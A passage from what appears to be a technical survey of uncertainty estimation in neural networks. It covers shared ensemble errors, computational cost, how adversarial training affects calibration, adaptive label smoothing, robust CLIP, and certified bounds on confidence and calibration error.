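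*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods of estimating uncertainty on general-knowledge questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks, using five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The two best methods overall, Deg and EigV, sample several answers and compare their meanings in pairs. Deg measures how similar the answers are on average, and EigV estimates how many distinct meanings they contain. No method was equally effective on every task, and results depended on whether the model wrote out its reasoning first.

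Larger models generally had lower uncertainty estimates in this study. This is desirable only to the extent that they also make fewer errors, because a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

### Stable but wrong answers

Agreement among the members of an ensemble is weak evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. On clean CIFAR-10 images, Zamyatin and colleagues' single network had an error rate of 5.9% and their ensemble 4.8%. If three such networks made independent errors, a majority of them would be wrong on only about 1% of images. Most errors therefore seem to be shared. This is unsurprising, because the members have the same design and learn from the same data, including any wrong labels and misleading clues.

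Shared errors also occur on unfamiliar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters, and most methods still made predictions with high confidence. The decision regions of separately trained networks can overlap even far from the training data, and the networks agree on inputs in the overlap.

A language model that has learned a widespread misconception may repeat it in every sample, giving a semantic entropy of zero. Drawing more samples would measure the model's consistency more precisely but would not reveal the error. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a wrong fact asserted with low entropy as the worst case for detection.

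A disturbance can expose an error only if it affects the error's cause. The quantized Qwen3-0.6B model is biased toward answering "A", so it might choose the same option however the question is reworded, but a different one if the options are reordered. Testing for a suspected weakness therefore requires a disturbance that acts on it.

An unstable prediction may still be correct, since its input may lie close to the decision boundary. An attacker can also distort these confidence estimates, as Galil and El-Yaniv did with both ensembles and dropout.

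### The cost in computation

Most of these methods multiply the computation needed for each prediction. The table follows Ovadia and colleagues' comparison, where one ordinary network counts as 1 and k is the number of samples or ensemble members.

| Method | Computation per prediction | Stored parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | about 1 | 1 |
| Dropout | k | 1 |
| Variational inference | k | 2 |
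| Variational inference, last layer only | slightly above 1 | slightly above 1 |
| Ensemble | k | k |

An ensemble also requires k training runs. Gal and Ghahramani point out that dropout's forward passes can run in parallel, which saves time but not computation. Sampling only the last layer takes much less computation because the earlier layers run once. If the last layer accounts for 1% of the computation, 20 samples require 1.19 times as much computation as one ordinary prediction. However, Ovadia and colleagues found that last-layer variational inference was no better calibrated than a single network on corrupted ImageNet images.

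The number of samples used varies widely. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) uses ensembles of three networks and 20 dropout runs, while *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses ten runs for dropout and variational inference. ODIN needs one gradient calculation and a second run of the network.

Sampling ten answers from a language model takes about ten times as much text generation as sampling one. Checking every pair of answers adds 45 comparisons, usually made by a second model. Methods that reword the question must also generate the paraphrases. *Inv-Entropy* (2025), for example, uses ChatGPT to write nine paraphrases of each question, and the tested model answers these and the original.

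## Training and certifying networks for stable confidence

Running a network repeatedly shows how unstable its predictions are. Training can reduce this instability by making confidence less sensitive to a disturbance, and certification can give a mathematical limit on how much an attacker can change it. The methods differ in what they stabilise, and a network can become more stable under attack while its confidence on ordinary images gets worse.

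### Adversarial training and overconfidence

Adversarial training is meant to protect the predicted class, but it also changes confidence. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared each of 71 adversarially trained image classifiers from RobustBench with an ordinarily trained network of the same design. Nearly all were convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and only five were for ImageNet.

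Overconfidence, defined as the mean confidence in wrong predictions, was consistently lower in the adversarially trained networks than in their ordinary counterparts, on both clean and attacked images. Extra data may explain some of the difference, because many of the adversarially trained networks had also learned from data that their counterparts did not receive.

The adversarially trained networks were generally also less confident in their correct predictions, so lower overconfidence in this sense doesn't imply better calibration. A network that is right 85% of the time but always has a confidence of 0.3 is hardly overconfident, yet its ECE is 0.55. Grabinski and colleagues do report a lower mean ECE for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, 0.19 against 0.67 for the ordinary ones. But 0.67 is far too large to be the usual average gap between confidence and accuracy, since most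 of the ordinary networks were about 95% accurate and highly confident. The paper's general formula also covers the largest gap in any bin, which might explain the figure.

On clean images, adversarial training did not make confidence better at identifying errors. For an 18-layer ResNet, the AUROC was 0.90 after ordinary training and 0.85 for one adversarially trained version. Under PGD, the stepwise gradient attack, it fell to 0.09 for the ordinary network and rose to 0.96 for the adversarially trained one. PGD can push an ordinary network's prediction far into a wrong class, where confidence is high. Against an adversarially trained network, it probably succeeds mainly on images that are already close to the decision boundary and doesn't move them far past it.

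This advantage depended on the type of disturbance. Ordinary networks identified their errors about as well as adversarially trained ones against an attack that alters random squares of the image. The adversarially trained networks did worse on images with fog or altered brightness, contrast or saturation.

### More stable but less calibrated

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) tests four attacks that leave the predicted class unchanged, using an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. The table gives the calibration error before the attack and after the most damaging of the four, measured by a version of the ECE with equal numbers of predictions in each bin.

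| Network | Limit per colour value | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 2/255 | 3.7% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 2/255 | 9.0% | 13.5% |

Adversarial training made the calibration error more stable on both data sets. On ImageNet, it greatly reduced the damage from an attack. On CIFAR-10, however, the ordinary network was better calibrated under attack than the adversarially trained network was without an attack.

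The poor calibration comes mostly from underconfidence. Ledda and colleagues measured it in 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, using a signed calibration error that distinguishes underconfidence from overconfidence. On clean images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and seven of the eight ImageNet networks were underconfident. In those 14 CIFAR-10 networks, confidence was too low by 0.09 to 0.39. Even after an attack designed to raise confidence, only five of the CIFAR-10 networks and four of the ImageNet networks were overconfident.

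Underconfidence therefore helps protect against attackers who want to raise confidence, but not against those who want to lower it, for example to overload the people who review doubtful cases. Under an attack that lowered confidence, the network that was already underconfident by 0.39 became underconfident by 0.44.

Ledda and colleagues explain the underconfidence with a calculation for two classes. Let z be the true probability that an image belongs to class A, and let β be how far an attacker can move the network's probability in either direction. Ordinary training has its lowest loss when the network's probability equals z. Under adversarial training, the loss on images that truly belong to A depends on the network's probability minus β, and the best value is

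z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the network should output 0.82 instead of 0.9. The derivation treats β as fixed, although training changes how far an attacker can move the probability.

The measure of stability is the range of entropies that an attacker can produce for an image. On CIFAR-10, the average width of this range was between 0.34 and 0.92 across networks, excluding one whose misleading gradients made its result unreliable. The maximum possible entropy is 2.3. The network with the widest range had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, while one with a robust accuracy of 49.3% had a narrower range of 0.82. A network's place on a robustness leaderboard is therefore an incomplete guide to how stable its confidence is.

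The network with the widest range also failed badly at recognising unfamiliar images when they were attacked. Its entropy distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of ten CIFAR-100 classes with an AUROC of 0.840 without an attack, but only 0.348 when the CIFAR-100 photographs were attacked. For another adversarially trained network, the AUROC fell only from 0.836 to 0.674.

Temperature scaling with a T below 1 could correct average underconfidence. But it multiplies all the logits by a number above 1, so it would also widen the range of many confidences and reduce their stability.

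### Adaptive label smoothing

Qin and colleagues wanted to improve calibration without training on attacked images. Their method builds on label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct class during training. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Because the correct class's target is below 1, training no longer pushes the network's confidence toward 1.

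Their adaptive version smooths the labels of easily attacked images more. It works as follows:

1. Sort the training images into ten equal groups by their distance to the decision boundary, estimated with the same attack as before.
2. Do the same for a separate set of validation images.
3. After each pass through the training data, compare mean confidence with accuracy in each validation group.
4. Adjust the target for the correct class in the matching training group by

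new target = old target − a · (confidence − accuracy)

where a is a step size. If a validation group has a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, a step size of 0.1 lowers the target by 0.01. Confidence would be a poor basis for sorting the training images, because the network fits nearly all of them with a confidence close to 1.

The table shows the mean ECE on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ensembles have five members.

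| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| Label smoothing, one strength | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| Adaptive label smoothing | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Adaptive smoothing fitted to the ensemble | 4.4% | 4.0% |

A single network with adaptive smoothing matched the ensemble on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. The last row shows the results when the targets were adjusted according to the average prediction of all five networks. When the targets were instead adjusted separately for each network, the ensemble's ECE on corrupted ImageNet was 5.1%, worse than the ordinary ensemble's. Averaging already lowers confidence, so smoothing each member separately may lower it too much.

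On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, adaptive smoothing had an ECE of 14.2%, compared with 14.0% for temperature scaling and 18.2% for ordinary training. Its ECE fell to 13.2% when Qin and colleagues recomputed the distances to the boundary throughout training. They did not do this on ImageNet because of the computation it requires.

The method hardly changed accuracy on CIFAR-100, and it adds no computation when the network is in use. The extra computation comes mainly from attacking the training images. The method uses these attacks only to decide how confident the network should be, so better calibration on corrupted images is not evidence that the confidence is harder for an attacker to change.

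### Lower confidence on attacked images

Standard adversarial training sets full confidence in the correct label as the target, even for attacked images. In 2020, David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele proposed confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which lowers the target confidence as the perturbation grows. As Grabinski and colleagues describe it, clean images keep their ordinary labels, while attacked images should get the same probability for every class. If the target fell linearly on a ten-class task, an image with half the maximum perturbation would have a target of 0.55 for its correct class. A system could then reject attacked images because of their low confidence.

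Confidence-calibrated training needs a network whose confidence stays low beyond the decision boundary. The 10,000-pixel classifier can't meet this requirement, because its confidence rises again once an attack has crossed the boundary. The training method resembles ACET but starts from real photographs, whereas ACET lowers confidence on adjusted noise images.

The method trains the network to lower its confidence on attacked images, so it does not protect against an attacker who wants the system to reject correct predictions. Qin and colleagues found that this form of adversarial training did not consistently improve calibration on clean images.

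### Adversarially tuned CLIP models

Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* that attacks often make CLIP, which matches images with class descriptions, both less accurate and more certain. On CIFAR-10, its uncertainty could be lower for attacked images than for clean ones, even when the attack changed each colour value by at most 1/255. They observed the same trend on several other data sets. This can happen when an attack moves an image well past the decision boundary.

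Earlier methods for making CLIP robust adjust its image encoder but not its text encoder. Many move an attacked image's features towards the description of the correct class. Lu and colleagues argue that this ignores how similar the image should be to the other classes. For instance, a picture of a wolf should still resemble the description of a dog more than that of a truck.

Their method also keeps track of the overall level of similarity, which softmax discards. Each class gets an amount of evidence

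α_k = exp[(s_k + 1) / 0.07]

where s_k is the similarity between the image and class k, from −1 to 1. As in the Dirichlet networks mentioned earlier, these amounts define a distribution over the class probabilities. The mean probability of a class is its share of the total evidence.

Suppose there are two classes, and one image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 while another has 0.20 and 0.15. The first class gets a probability of 0.67 for both images, but the first image has about four times as much evidence, since exp(0.1/0.07) = 4.2. Training is designed to keep both the relative similarities and the amount of evidence of an attacked image close to those of the clean image.

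The measure of uncertainty due to lack of evidence is C / (total evidence + C), where C is the number of classes. When similarities are above zero, this measure is always below one in a million, so it can rank inputs but is not a probability of error.

Lu and colleagues report better-calibrated uncertainty under attack, preserved accuracy on clean images, and competitive robustness across 16 single-label image data sets and one multi-label data set. The attacks in their main illustration try to change the predicted class. An attack aimed at the evidence would be a harder test of whether the uncertainty is stable.

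### Guarantees for the class and for confidence

Training can make known attacks less effective, but a stronger attack may still succeed. Standard randomized smoothing guarantees that no attack within a given ℓ2 radius changes the predicted class, but it doesn't limit how much the confidence can change. An attacker might therefore still lower a confidence of 0.99 to just above that of the runner-up class.

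Emde and colleagues use a 2020 result by Kumar and others that also limits the confidence for a single input. The smoothed confidence z is the base network's average probability for the leading class over many noisy copies. If the noise has strength σ, no perturbation of size R or less can move z outside the range from

Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − R/σ) to Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + R/σ)

The proof is closely related to the one for the class guarantee.

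With σ = 0.5, the image in the 10,000-pixel example has a smoothed confidence of 0.87. The formula guarantees that this confidence stays between 0.73 and 0.95 for perturbations up to 0.25, while the true range is about 0.84 to 0.90. The guaranteed range is wider because it must also hold for a base network whose confidence jumps from 0 to 1. A second version of the guarantee gives significantly narrower ranges by using the whole distribution of confidences over the noisy copies instead of only their average.

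Stronger noise also narrows the range, because R/σ becomes smaller, but it lowers accuracy. The computation is considerable too; Emde and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

### The worst calibration error over a dataset

Even with a limit on each confidence, finding how badly calibrated the network could become over a whole dataset takes a further calculation, which is simple for the Brier score. Emde and colleagues use a version that averages the squared difference between confidence and correctness, where a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The worst (highest) score occurs when every correct prediction has the lowest confidence in its range and every wrong one has the highest.

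The ECE takes more work because it averages predictions within bins, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose an attacker can give a correct prediction any confidence from 0.60 to 0.80 and a wrong one any from 0.55 to 0.65. The table compares two of the attacker's possible choices, using bins of width 0.1.

| Confidence of correct prediction | Confidence of wrong prediction | Brier score | ECE |
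|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.125 |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.495 |

In the first row, both predictions fall into the same bin, which has an accuracy of 0.5 and a mean confidence of 0.625. In the second row, the wrong prediction moves into the next bin, so the two errors no longer cancel and the ECE quadruples, although the Brier score falls.

To find the worst ECE, one must therefore choose a bin for each prediction as well as a confidence within that bin. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem that combines yes-or-no choices with continuous values. Each prediction must go into exactly one bin, and the bin must overlap with its guaranteed range. The program maximizes

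(1/N) · Σ_bins | Σ (correctness − confidence) |

where N is the number of predictions and the inner sum runs over the predictions in one bin.

They solve the program with a numerical method that updates different groups of variables in turn. The method always converged in their experiments, but it may stop below the program's true maximum, so the result is only an approximate bound. On the other hand, the program assumes that an attacker can reach every confidence in the guaranteed ranges, which makes it too pessimistic.

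The bound also covers only predictions whose class the smoothing method can guarantee against attacks within the chosen radius.

Emde and colleagues then tried to lower the bound through training. They took adversarially trained networks and trained them further on perturbations that increase either the Brier score or the calibration error. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. Each calibration figure is the best among networks whose guaranteed accuracy is within three percentage points of the highest.

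| ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed accuracy | Calibration bound, standard adversarial training | Calibration bound, best new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The new training helped most at the larger radii, but the bounds there are still too high to be much use in practice. Even a radius of 0.20 is small. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than one step on the 8-bit scale.

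Training with perturbations that target the calibration error took only about 3% longer than standard adversarial training of smoothed networks. But on ImageNet the improvement was only 1–2%.

### A bound for each confidence bin

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, looked for a bound that works on an existing network without smoothing or retraining. For each confidence bin, they add three terms:

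measured error + √[ln(2/0.05) / (2m)] + L · R

The measured error is the gap between confidence and accuracy on clean images. The second term allows for sampling error with m images in the bin and a 5% risk of being wrong. In the third term, L estimates how fast confidence can change in that bin, and R is the largest permitted ℓ2 perturbation. The bound counts only images far enough from the bin's edges that an attacker can't move them out of it, according to the same estimate.

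Suppose the 10,000-pixel classifier has a measured error of 0.05 in a bin of 100 images, all with confidence 0.88. The sampling term is 0.136. L, the length of the confidence gradient, is p(1 − p)‖w‖₂ = 0.105, so the last term is 0.0105 when R = 0.1. The bound is about 0.20, and most of it comes from the small sample. With 1,000 images, the sampling term would fall to 0.043.

The last term is an estimate rather than a limit, because the gradient can grow as the image moves. In the example, the largest possible fall in confidence is 0.0109, slightly more than the estimated 0.0105. The error can be far larger in a steeper network. If all the weights were 100 times as large, the estimated fall in confidence for an image with a margin of 5 would be 0.07, but an attacker could lower the margin by 10 and change the image's class.

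Such a change of class would also affect accuracy, which the sampling term does not account for. A true limit on confidence would solve this problem in bins above 0.5, since a class that keeps more than half of the probability remains the predicted class. The gradient estimate can't guarantee that the class keeps that much.

Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 medical image classification tasks with R = 0.1. They report coverage (the share of bins in which the actual error stayed below the bound) and tightness (the average distance between the actual error and the bound). The table gives averages over the eight tasks whose test images came from the same source as the images used to compute the bound. Each range spans the results for random noise and four gradient-based attacks.

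| Network | Coverage | Tightness |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, tiny | 0.91–0.99 | 0.32–0.45 |
| Vision transformer, small | 0.90–0.98 | 0.39–0.50 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.44–0.59 |

Two simpler methods, which use the calibration error measured on perturbed images as the bound, had a coverage of at most 0.48 on these tasks. But a loose bound can easily achieve high coverage, and a bound of 1 for every bin would always hold. With an average distance of 0.4, a bin with an actual error of 0.05 might have a bound of 0.45, and a doctor could not conclude from such a bound that a confidence of 0.9 is trustworthy.

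Some bins contained so few images that Fillioux and colleagues used one sampling term for all bins, which can understate the uncertainty in the sparse ones. On the three tasks whose test images differed from the earlier images, ResNet-18's coverage fell to between 0.23 and 0.57. Fillioux and colleagues describe the work as an exploratory first step.

### Outside the guarantees

All these guarantees concern small changes to particular images. Heavy fog or reduced contrast changes an image by much more than the certified radii. A bound on calibration error also doesn't apply to photographs from a new source, because the network's accuracy or confidence may differ there from the measured values. The class and confidence of a single unfamiliar image can be certified, but this would only prove that small changes to the image have a limited effect on the answer, which may still be meaningless.

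The guarantees also assume that the weights don't change after certification. Quantization or a hardware fault changes them, so the resulting network needs a new certificate. Training for noise-tolerant weights doesn't remove this need, since it lowers the average effect of random noise without proving a limit on that effect. Calibration bounds, like temperature scaling, depend on correct labels.

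A bound on calibration error also doesn't protect the ranking of predictions, but the limits on individual confidences sometimes can. If a correct prediction has a guaranteed range of 0.75 to 0.95 and a wrong one has 0.55 to 0.70, no permitted attack can reverse their order. If the ranges overlap, an attack might be able to reverse it.
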